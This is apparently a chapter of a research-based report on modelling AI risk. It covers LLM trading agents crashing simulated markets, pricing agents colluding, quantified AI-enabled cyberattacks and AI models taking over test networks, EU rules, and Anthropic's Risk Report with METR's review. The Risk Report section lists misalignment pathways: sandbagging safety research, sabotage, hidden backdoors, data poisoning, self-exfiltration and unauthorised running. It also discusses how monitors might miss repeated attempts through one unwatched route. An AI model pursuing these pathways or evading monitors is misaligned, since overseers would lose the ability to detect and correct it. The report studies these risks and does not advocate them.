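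Better records narrowed the dispute but didn't end it. Records of orders and trades don't contain the trading programs' rules or show what the programs would have done if one order had been missing, and nobody can rerun the crash to find out. Investigators of AI agents can sometimes rerun an incident. Anthropic changed one piece of evidence at a time when it replayed its models' break-ins, and researchers can do the same with a simulated market.

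### Copies of one model in a falling market

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), written for Australia's Gradient Institute, describes six ways agents can fail together. One is "monoculture collapse", where agents built on similar models share a weakness and fail on the same input. Unlike the copying in Vaid's experiments, this doesn't require the agents to see one another's work. In "cascading reliability failures", one agent's mistake passes to others and grows. A market can turn monoculture collapse into a cascade, because each sale lowers the price that every other agent reads.

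Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, measured how this could happen. They showed three language models various market situations in which the model held 300 shares. An unsourced headline about an SEC investigation led gpt-5.6-luna to sell in 77% of cases and the DeepSeek and Gemini models in all cases, nearly always the whole holding. The researchers then simulated a market with up to 800 agents that bought and sold at the rates they had measured. They count a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. These are the results for agents that behave like the DeepSeek model:

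| Shock | Fall without agents | Result with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fake headline | 0.1% | Flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 92% with 200 and all runs with 300 or more |
| Ordinary sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes | 2.6% | Flash crash in 32% of runs with 200 agents and 94% with 300 |
| Larger sale that causes a crash like that of 2010 | 9.2% | Fall of 13.8% with 200 agents, 17.3% with 400 and 23.7% with 800 |

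Two hundred agents together hold 60,000 shares, half the number in the ordinary sale that the market absorbs. Their sales do more damage because they all arrive within one four-minute decision cycle.

The threat in the second row needs no attacker, and it depends heavily on the model. The DeepSeek model tends to sell after a large fall if its position is losing money, which can push the price down further and trigger more selling. gpt-5.6-luna doesn't trade on price changes alone, so its agents made no difference to the ordinary sale. It also held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions after two real hoaxes, usually because the news needed confirmation, while the other two models mostly sold. A market with a mixture of models might therefore withstand some false reports that would crash a market where every agent runs the same model. But all three models sold everything on the fake press release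 that sank Emulex's share price in 2000, so using different models doesn't protect a market when they share a weakness.

Shared weaknesses of this kind may be common. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which ten AI forecasters were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. If all pairs of forecasters are equally correlated, the usual formula for *n* forecasters with correlation *r* is:

effective number = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

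A result of 1.4 then implies a correlation of about 0.68. A company that asks ten similar agents to check a payment would get far fewer than ten independent opinions.

The crash rates are rough. The simulated agents are simplified versions of published designs, they all trade one thinly traded stock, and each selling rate comes from nine answers per situation. When Wang and Saxena resampled those answers, the share of runs in which 300 DeepSeek-like agents turned the ordinary sale into a crash ranged from 40% to 100%. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) calls such crashes only mechanistically plausible. But the conditions for them are becoming more common. The broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents by September 2026.

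### High prices without an agreement

Agents can also harm people by settling into a stable pattern. If two shops' pricing agents both keep prices high, customers pay more, even though neither agent has made an error or messaged the other. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Fish and colleagues in which language-model agents reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small changes in the prompt changed the price greatly. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), prompts tuned for profit made coordination more stable.

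It is less clear why the prices stay high. In a cartel, each member expects the others to punish a price cut. Fish and colleagues found signs of this in the agents' written reasoning, which mentioned price wars, and in how the agents' prices followed each other. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, object that prices also move together when each firm only pursues its own current profit. They tested for punishment directly by copying a running simulated market, forcing one agent to cut its price in the copy, and comparing the rival's next move in the two versions.

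A small model learned to keep prices high and never respond to a cut when it was trained against a rival that copied its last price, but it learned to match cuts when it was trained against a rival that undercut it. When each version played against a copy of itself, both earned profits 96% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. Yet only the second version responded to cuts at all, and a 10% cut lost money in only four of nine training runs. Of the nine pricing agents that were prompted but not trained this way, only one punished cuts, and most agents that wrote about price wars never started one.

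*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that competition authorities act on firms' conduct and don't need to know how an agent reasons. Conduct is enough to establish that customers are overpaying, but the remedy depends on how the agents keep prices high. If an agent follows a fixed habit, its owner can correct it independently. If agents keep prices high because they expect retaliation, somebody has to change how they interact. In the paper's experiments, two patient agents raised prices by 22%, three by 36% and five by only 3%, and pairing a language model with an older type of learning algorithm prevented sustained coordination. More competitors and more varied software may therefore help, although the increase from two agents to three shows that an extra competitor doesn't always lower prices.

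A trading pause would do nothing here, because it reacts to sudden movements and a quietly inflated price doesn't move.

### Circuit breakers for agents without an exchange

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts activity when a measured quantity crosses a limit. CME's circuit breaker worked, or at least did no harm, but most AI agents operate under different conditions.

One difference is that the agents in Wang and Saxena's market decide only once every four minutes, so a five-second pause would usually end before an agent had looked at the market again. The longer pause that US exchanges now use for large stocks did not help either. It starts only if the price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds, which never happened in 300 runs with the fake headline. Two controls outside the model worked: a ten-minute freeze on new orders after an abnormal fall within a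 minute, and a hard limit on each agent's losses. None of the 15 published trading designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model.

A trader in the E-mini can only buy, sell or wait, and the exchange needs to watch only one price. An office agent can also send mail, change permissions or delete files, and no single number shows when these actions have become dangerous. Investigators in 2010 had a record of every trade and the account that made it, while the messages and tool calls of agents from several companies are in separate logs, if they are recorded at all.

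Most importantly, all E-mini trading passes through one exchange, which can stop everybody at once. A company can build a similar safeguard for its own agents by routing their tool calls through one program that counts retries, refunds or deletions and halts them above a limit. Reid and colleagues cover this setting, in which one organisation controls every agent. Their warning that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents" applies even more when agents have different owners, but then nobody may have the authority to stop them all. If thousands of booking agents overload one airline's website, the airline can block them. The agents may then move to another airline's site, much as selling in 2010 continued in shares after the futures market paused.

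## Putting probabilities on AI-enabled cyberattacks

The flash crash left a record of every trade, but cyberattacks leave much poorer evidence because attackers rarely publish their failures and companies often keep quiet about breaches. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, have nevertheless tried to estimate how much damage attackers could do with AI. In December 2025, they and outside experts published the most developed quantitative causal models of AI risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

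### Fault trees and event trees

The method builds on fault trees, which work backwards from a failure, and event trees, which work forwards from a starting event. A fault tree has AND and OR gates like an attack tree, but it doesn't require an attacker. Engineers use it to find the smallest combinations of faults that are enough to cause an accident. An event tree branches wherever a safeguard may work or fail. A 1975 study of US nuclear reactor safety was the first to use these techniques on a large scale, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

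Suppose someone sends the travel-booking agent a fraudulent email. The mail filter misses 10% of such emails, the agent acts on every one that gets through, and the customer approves 20% of the resulting payments. The probability that both safeguards fail is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so one fraudulent email in 50 leads to a loss.

When an attacker can try several independent routes, with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance that at least one works is:

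1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…

Murray and colleagues add a CHOICE gate for routes that exclude each other. For example, an attacker who has an insider carry out stolen data on a USB stick may not want to risk a hidden network channel as well. Two routes with a 40% chance each give a combined 64% at an OR gate but only 40% at a CHOICE gate. MATRA's scale of low, moderate and high can't represent this difference.

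### From a benchmark score to annual damage

The method has six steps:

1. **Choose scenarios.** The team combined types of attacker, target and attack, which can give 560 combinations, and reduced them to nine. It favoured attacks that have been common in the past and removed implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking a power grid.
2. **Break each scenario into steps.** The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics. The team kept only tactics whose failure would end the attack.
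3. **Set a baseline without AI.** The team used incident reports and statistics, and an expert reviewed each model. As a check, the team falsified three of the 12 probabilities that it sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three.
4. **Choose a measure of AI ability for each step.** The team used two benchmarks: Cybench, which has 40 capture-the-flag exercises, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws from programmes that pay people for finding them.
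5. **Estimate the effect of AI.** Experts consider a particular benchmark task and estimate how likely an attacker would be to succeed at a step if this were the hardest task that the attacker's AI could solve.
6. **Simulate.** A program draws a value for each input from the range an expert gave, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. The result is a range of annual damage instead of a single figure.

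The calculation multiplies four quantities:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × *P* × damage per successful attack

*P* is the probability that a whole attack succeeds. It is the product of the probabilities of the steps, each estimated on the condition that the attack has got that far:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*

The scenario with the most evidence is ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. In this scenario, a group of about ten criminals with around $1 million in resources breaks in through a public-facing web application, copies the victim's data, encrypts the files and demands a ransom. This table shows the baseline for six steps and the reasons human or simulated experts gave for expecting AI to help or not.

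| Step | Chance without AI | Likely effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Break in | 60% | Could bring the chance close to 100%, because the harder benchmark tasks involve exploiting similar flaws |
| Run malicious code | 50% | Helps weaker groups more than established ones |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | Saves time, but these groups can already exploit most openings |
| Spread through the network | 65% | Could automate hours of trial and error, but can't cross a properly isolated part of the network |
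| Encrypt the files | 80% | Helps little against offline backups |
| Obtain payment | About 30% | Helps little, because payment depends mostly on the victim's finances, backups and policies |

The first five probabilities multiply to 0.109, so about one attempt in nine ends with encrypted files. Including the sixth lowers the product to about 3%. The true figures may be slightly lower because the table leaves out any steps with a baseline of 85% or more, which the team didn't ask experts to re-estimate.

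The experts discussed a starting figure of 200 groups. Suppose each group makes ten attempts per year and an attack that encrypts the files costs the victim $500,000. The expected damage is then 200 × 10 × 0.109 × $500,000, or about $109 million per year. If AI raises each of the five probabilities by a tenth (from 60% to 66%, for example), *P* rises by a factor of 1.1⁵, or 1.61, and the damage reaches about $176 million. Someone evaluating one step at a time could easily dismiss each of these changes as minor.

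### What the nine models found

Human experts estimated the effect of AI only for the small-business ransomware scenario. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine accepted. Each had to make 50 estimates, covering ten inputs at five levels of AI ability, and give a range and reasons for each. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop and estimated again.

This process takes weeks or months, so the team used simulated experts for the other eight scenarios. It gave the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional profiles, such as malware analyst and network defender, and asked for estimates from each. One human expert then looked for implausible answers.

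In the models, the best AI of autumn 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs. No single input drove the increase across the scenarios, and neither weak nor strong attackers consistently benefited more from AI. Expected damage was higher still when the team assumed an AI that could solve even the hardest benchmark tasks.

In the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, expected damage fell. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall comes from how they expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as a ransom, the team calculates an average from the lowest, most likely and highest values:

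average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6

In an invented baseline, a ransom is most likely $1 million but could be anywhere from $0.5 million to $10 million, which gives an average of about $2.4 million. If a simulated expert estimates that AI raises the most likely value to $1.1 million but gives a range of only $0.8–1.5 million, the average drops to about $1.1 million. AI then appears to cut the average ransom by more than half, even though the expert believes it makes the typical ransom larger.

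The team could compare human and simulated experts on the small-business scenario. The two groups' probabilities differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Multiplying three quantities that are each 70% too low gives a total that is 97% too low. The human experts' estimates implied much larger increases in total damage, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. If the human experts were right, the other eight models may greatly understate the effect of AI, but nobody has checked either group's estimates against actual damage.

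The human estimates had problems too. One expert's estimate for an input with AI was only a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Several found it hard to judge what success at hacking exercises implies about negotiating a ransom. This problem affects the phishing result even more, because neither benchmark tests deception. The largest increase in the study, for phishing, therefore comes from simulated experts who had to infer an AI's skill at writing fraudulent emails from its skill at finding software flaws.

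The level of "current" AI was also a rough estimate. The best system the team knew of had solved five BountyBench tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding the 15th would exceed 113, so the team treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones.

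Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They consider the models more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which step of an attack to defend against. Publishing numbers also lets experts see exactly where they disagree, which is difficult when a risk assessment only calls an increase "significant".

### Steps that succeed or fail together

Suppose that an attack has three steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of the time. If they always succeed or fail together, it succeeds 50% of the time. The formula covers both cases because it uses the chance of each step given that the earlier steps succeeded. For the second and third steps, that chance is 0.5 if the steps are independent and 1 if they succeed or fail together. But an expert may estimate each step separately and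 overlook what success at the earlier steps implies about the later ones.

When attackers use AI, the steps of an attack are likely to be dependent, because the same model may help with all of them. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model good at creating malware is probably also good at evading detection. Suppose an attack has three steps, and half of all attackers have a strong model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time, while the others have a weak one that succeeds 10% of the time. The average success rate for each step is 50%, but the chance of completing all three is (0.9³ + 0.1³)/2, or 36.5%, compared with 12.5% if the steps were independent. An attacker who completes the first step probably has the strong model, so an expert should put the chance of completing the second at 82%.

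Murray and colleagues handle part of this by having experts estimate each step for an AI of a stated ability, assuming the previous step succeeded. But a benchmark score can't capture everything the steps have in common. Some of the experts thought that different skills were more closely correlated in older AI models, and that newer training methods can produce a model that is excellent at coding but no better at persuasion. The link between breaking in and obtaining payment may therefore have weakened while the links between the technical steps remained strong.

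Attempts can also depend on one another. Touzet and colleagues give the example of attackers who use what they learned from 100 failed attempts in their 101st. A model that treats attempts as independent will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds.

The number of attackers probably also depends on their chance of success, because criminals prefer attacks that work. Suppose AI is equally likely to have a small effect, with 200 attacks per year and 10% success, or a large one, with 600 attacks per year and 30% success. Multiplying the averages gives 400 × 0.2 = 80 successful attacks per year, but the average of the two cases is (20 + 180)/2 = 100. The simulation captures some of this dependence, because each run takes all its inputs from the same expert, and an expert who expects a large effect on one input may expect it on others.

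Modelling every such link would take a lot of work. With *n* inputs there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the ten inputs in the ransomware scenario form 45. If the nine experts had to estimate how strongly each pair is linked at five levels of AI ability, each would have 225 questions to answer in addition to the original 50. Jackson and colleagues warn that these extra estimates could be so uncertain that they defeat the purpose. A practical compromise is to model only the strongest shared causes, such as the attacker's skill, as separate inputs that affect several steps.

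### Bayesian networks and risk thresholds

A Bayesian network is a diagram for calculations of this kind, in which each variable has a table giving its probability for every combination of values of its direct causes. Murray and colleagues use a simple one to represent their chains of steps. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose a broader network to help decide when an AI model's risk has become unacceptable. They criticise many companies' thresholds for relying only on what a model can do or on narrow threat scenarios, with little evidence about the resulting harm. Their network can include defences as well as attackers' abilities, so whether an AI model exceeds the threshold can depend on how strong the defences are.

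They use phishing as their case study. Here is a much smaller network of the same kind, with invented numbers. In it, the probability that an employee clicks on a fraudulent link depends on whether the email is convincing and whether the company has a good filter.

| Email | Good filter? | Chance of a click |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing | No | 40% |
| Convincing | Yes | 10% |
| Unconvincing | No | 10% |
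| Unconvincing | Yes | 1% |

If 60% of fraudulent emails are convincing and half of companies have a good filter, the overall chance of a click is about 17%. If a new test shows that AI makes 90% of the emails convincing, analysts change that one number and the result rises to 23%. An investigator can also use the network to reason backwards from a click to its cause. With the original numbers, if the investigator knows only that somebody clicked, the probability that the email was convincing is about 87%.

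Such tables grow quickly. A variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 rows, and one with ten three-level causes needs 59,049. Murray and colleagues describe a shortcut in which analysts estimate only how likely each cause is to produce the effect by itself, then combine the estimates with the formula for an OR gate. This takes ten numbers instead of 1,024, but it assumes that the causes act independently. That assumption would be wrong for this example, because the filter works by blocking the email.

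Analysts can work around the ban on loops by copying each variable for every time period. In the earlier example of the retailer whose staff review its agents' work, Monday's accepted errors would lead to Tuesday's repairs, which would shorten Tuesday's reviews. But a month of daily copies makes a very large network, and analysts still have to know how strong each link is.

This lack of data is the hardest limit to overcome. A network produces an exact percentage even if every number in it is a guess. But it also shows which guesses affect the result most, so researchers know what to measure first.

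*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, proposes less precise estimates. According to Jackson and colleagues, assessors go through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect. For each, they consider harm from incompetence as well as from competence. They then place the severity and likelihood of each harm in broad bands that span orders of magnitude, record their assumptions, and collect the results in a report card. Including incompetence makes the method suit AI agents better than a model that begins with a criminal, because an agent can also cause harm by misreading a hotel's note. But the likelihood formula multiplies the chances that a capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that harm follows, and the misuse term doesn't fit an accident. Murray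 and colleagues also think the search could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. Broad bands avoid overstating weak evidence, but they can't show whether a safeguard that halves a risk is worth its cost.

### How the models have aged

Murray and colleagues designed their risk models so that analysts could estimate the risk from a new AI model using its benchmark scores, without another round of interviews. This works only while strong AI models still get different scores on the benchmarks. In the autumn of 2025, the best results the team used were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench, which seemed to leave plenty of room for higher scores.

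AI models have improved very quickly since then. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them on simulated company networks. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a full 32-step attack on one of these networks. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports on the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded that rate. Over a year, the November rate multiplies the length by 2.8 and the February rate by 5.9.

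In December 2026, the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. These two OpenAI models took over the simulated network without human help in every run they completed. The network was hardened, nobody had planted a way in, and both models did original security research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The median attack with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. The institute had switched the safeguards off, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended.

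The institute says the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. OpenAI gives this rating to a model that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests anything so demanding, so the top of the 2025 scale is probably too low to describe current models. These are the main inputs of the ransomware model that analysts would have to reconsider:

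| Input | Evidence from the December result | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of AI ability | Both models took over a hardened network | Replace the two benchmarks with harder tests |
| The technical steps, from breaking in to spreading | Success in every completed run, but without defenders | Raise the estimates and add a step for escaping detection |
| Attempts per attacker | A median cost of $168 per attack | Re-estimate, with separate limits for money and for the risk of arrest |
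| Number of attackers | The safeguards were off | Add the chance that a criminal gets an unrestricted model |
| Payment and size of ransom | None | Keep the old estimates until data on payments changes |

The number of attempts may matter most. If AI made the first four steps certain and encryption still worked 80% of the time, *P* would rise about sevenfold, from 11% to 80%. *P* can never exceed 100%, but the number of attempts has no such limit. A group with $1 million could pay for nearly 6,000 attacks at $168 each. In the 2025 models, however, attempts were never the largest cause of a change in risk, because the simulated experts predicted that fear of the police and lack of infrastructure would hold criminals back. Cheaper attacks remove neither obstacle, but they make it more important to find out how strong each one is.

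Estimates also need a separate input for attackers' access to AI. Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers could use a model's full abilities, either by getting round its safeguards or by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in its cyber tests. The gap had narrowed by early 2026, but AISI warns that this doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the best models' more recent jumps in ability. A criminal who can't get past OpenAI's safeguards may have to wait for an open-weight model of similar ability, which gives defenders some time.

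The 2025 estimates for attacks on large power companies are probably out of date too. The simulated experts consistently reasoned that AI could not yet give meaningful help with sophisticated exploits, but both Astra models have since done original research that makes this reasoning outdated. However, the December success rate may not carry over to a real power company, where security staff would be trying to stop the attack.

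Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a harder test, in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none at the highest level, "elite", so there is room to measure further progress. But the model did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so analysts who switched to this test still could not assume that a model can solve everything below its hardest success. It would be safer to ask experts about a model's full set of results.

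One of the old predictions may now be testable. A ransomware model predicted that once AI could solve the hardest BountyBench tasks, each criminal group would carry out many more attacks that both steal and encrypt data. Murray and colleagues expected the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice. If criminals have had such AI for some time and the increase hasn't happened, the model's estimate of attempts per attacker was probably too high.

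### What several interacting agents would require

Murray and colleagues note that their selection of scenarios may miss new kinds of threats, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with an AI worm. They thought that such threats would make up a fairly small part of the risk over the following 12 months. Within that time, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face, and researchers showed that injected text could spread between OpenClaw agents. The model would need at least four changes to cover such cases.

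An estimate of the probability of an AI-enabled cyberattack would have to account for dependence between copies of an agent. If ten agents attack independently and each has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. If they all run on the same AI model and fail for the same reason, that chance may be close to 10%. Dependence between the steps of an attack has the opposite effect, because it raises the chance that a single agent completes them all. An analyst who assumes independence could therefore overestimate the chance that at least one copy succeeds and underestimate the chance that a single agent completes every step.

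The number of attacks would also have to depend on earlier successes. In the 2025 formula, a successful attack adds to the damage but doesn't cause new attacks. A new formula could include *R*, the average number of new cases each case causes, as for injected instructions. If *R* is above 1, the model would need the size of the network and the speed of the response, because these determine where the spread stops.

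Accidents have no attackers to count, so they need the method's more general form, which starts with how often a triggering event occurs. For a company's agents, that frequency could be the number of tasks they perform multiplied by the share that go wrong. The company could take both figures from its own logs, so its baseline might be better than any available for cybercrime.

Agents and defenders react to each other during an incident. Jackson and colleagues suggest agent-based modelling, which simulates each participant and lets them interact, as Wang and Saxena did with their market of trading agents. Analysts could simulate the part of a failure chain where agents interact, then put the resulting range of outcomes into the larger calculation as a single step. They would still have to measure how the agents behave, and repeat the measurements whenever the underlying AI model changes.

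## The European duty to model systemic risk and what developers publish

Outside researchers often have to guess how AI agents behave, while developers have the transcripts, test results and incident logs. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to those models' advanced abilities. One way to comply is to follow a voluntary Code of Practice, which calls for something close to a causal threat model.

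### What Measure 3.3 asks for

The European Commission released the Code on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code's Safety and Security chapter as the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure advanced models. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies.

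Measure 3.3 of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, cited here from the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the official text, covers "systemic risk modelling", which the glossary defines as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise. Developers must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods, build on scenarios they have written for each risk, and take into account evidence such as test results, past incidents and expert interviews. They must always cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

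The Code doesn't name a method. It defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond "best practice", which is what developers of such models accept as best, so copying a competitor is not enough. But a developer could argue that a short flowchart, an STPA analysis or a model with probabilities meets the standard, though these differ greatly in how much they explain. The developer also decides how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed to make them, and it may express the final estimate as a single word, such as "moderate". It must record why it chose its methods, and the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, can ask to see that record.

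The Commission's enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). They allow the Commission to request information, get access to models and have models recalled. No published decision appears to have tested what "state of the art" means. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter warned that the AI Office needed many more specialists and supported a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff.

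### How the Code treats tools and other agents

The Code's list of possible sources of risk includes access to tools, interactions with other AI systems, and a model's tendency to collude or conflict with them. Developers consult this list when they identify risks. But Measure 3.3 doesn't require them to include a second agent in any pathway or to look for feedback loops.

The chapter also applies only to models and their developers, not to the products that other companies build with those models. The developer of the model behind the travel-booking agent should foresee that customers will connect it to email and payments, but could hardly foresee that a particular hotel's agent would repeat a fraudster's account number and so appear to confirm it. The two companies that run the agents are better placed to notice this, but the chapter doesn't require them to look for it. A lost deposit would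 be too small to count as systemic anyway, though an instruction that spread among hundreds of thousands of assistants might count.

Developers may also lack suitable tests. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the abilities and tendencies in the Code. None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI autonomously. About 59% of the questions came from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and none of the six benchmarks gives an agent a live system to act on, which makes the result less surprising. The result is a good reason not to rely on such benchmarks, but developers may have better tests of their own.

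The Code's rules on serious incidents require more causal detail than Measure 3.3 does. A developer must report the chain of events within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and provide a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident. These reports could supply the evidence that many causal models lack, but developers send them to authorities, not the public.

US state laws focus on publication. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks, along with incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither law has a direct equivalent of Measure 3.3, so a developer could publish a compliant framework that doesn't trace any pathway to harm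 step by step.

### What developers' frameworks contain

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%.

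Risk modelling is part of the risk identification category, which also covers classifying known risks and searching for unknown ones. The median score in that category was 16%, and combining the best practices would give 47%. Meta says that it maps causal pathways, but Stelling and colleagues found that it gives too little detail about the individual steps. Readers therefore can't tell what has to be true for one step to lead to the next, or where Meta could interrupt the chain.

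The scores measure what companies have committed to in writing, so a company with a thorough internal risk model could still score badly. They also measure whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. Most of the team worked at SaferAI, which produced the quantified cyberattack models, and one team member led the paper that the benchmark framework came from. It is therefore unsurprising that they value risk modelling highly.

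The ratings are a year old. Anthropic has since changed its policy and publishes regular risk reports, which are much more detailed than a framework. Outside evaluators have also begun to examine agents as well as documents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally.

### Anthropic's eight pathways

The fullest published argument about agents inside a developer is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August. It covers the company's models as of 15 July, chiefly Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that only Anthropic's staff could use. One part deals with misalignment: an AI model with powerful access inside an organisation might tamper with its systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The report sets out eight pathways:

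1. The model holds back effort across a wide range of safety research.
2. It sabotages particular safety projects.
3. It hides backdoors in code to help future misaligned models.
4. It poisons the training data of future models.
5. It copies itself to outside computers and operates there on its own.
6. It keeps running inside the company without permission.
7. It undermines research at other major AI developers.
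8. It undermines decisions in major governments.

The fourth pathway could form a loop, since a model trained on poisoned data might poison its successor's data. But none of the eight pathways starts with agents that cause harm only in combination. The spread of cheating in Vaid's teams would be hard to place on the list, because no agent there needed a plan beyond passing its own test.

Anthropic then divides misalignment into three kinds and makes a separate argument for each.

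| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's claim | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, across many situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and severe, in certain contexts only | Expected harm is low | Likely |

Most of this depends on another claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's oversight without being noticed. If the models do have these capabilities, a lack of evidence of misalignment is much less reassuring, and safeguards that depend on noticing misalignment are also likely to fail.

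Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Anthropic is right about covert capabilities. In that case, the chance of severe hidden misalignment is 2%, and safeguards would miss it 10% of the time. If Anthropic is wrong, the figures are 30% and 80%. Averaging each figure first and then multiplying gives 4.8% × 17%, or about 0.8%. The correct calculation keeps the two cases apart:

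0.9 × 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%

This is about three times as high, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the case in which Anthropic is wrong.

One part of the report does trace a chain step by step. Anthropic argues that a model trying to cause reversible harm inside the company would probably make several attempts, that many would happen where monitors could see them, that the monitors would catch at least one, and that staff would then act in time. If monitors catch each attempt 5% of the time, they will catch at least one of 50 attempts about 92% of the time. But this assumes the attempts are independent. If all 50 use the same unwatched route, the monitors may miss every one.

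Anthropic also claims that its threat modelling is sufficient, essentially because its staff thought hard about possible pathways and have a good answer to each one they found. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case used a stronger test. They drew up their own list of pathways and compared it with the one in the safety case.

### Why METR agreed but was not convinced

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on material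 withheld from the public version, they also thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Stelling and colleagues distinguish three common arguments for a model's safety: it can't do serious harm, controls would stop it, or it is unlikely to try. METR relied mainly on the first, which is the most likely to fail as models become more capable. Anthropic's report covers models up to mid-July, and the company has released newer ones since. METR's argument therefore needs to be checked again for each new model, even if the eight pathways stay the same.

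The review has limits too. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

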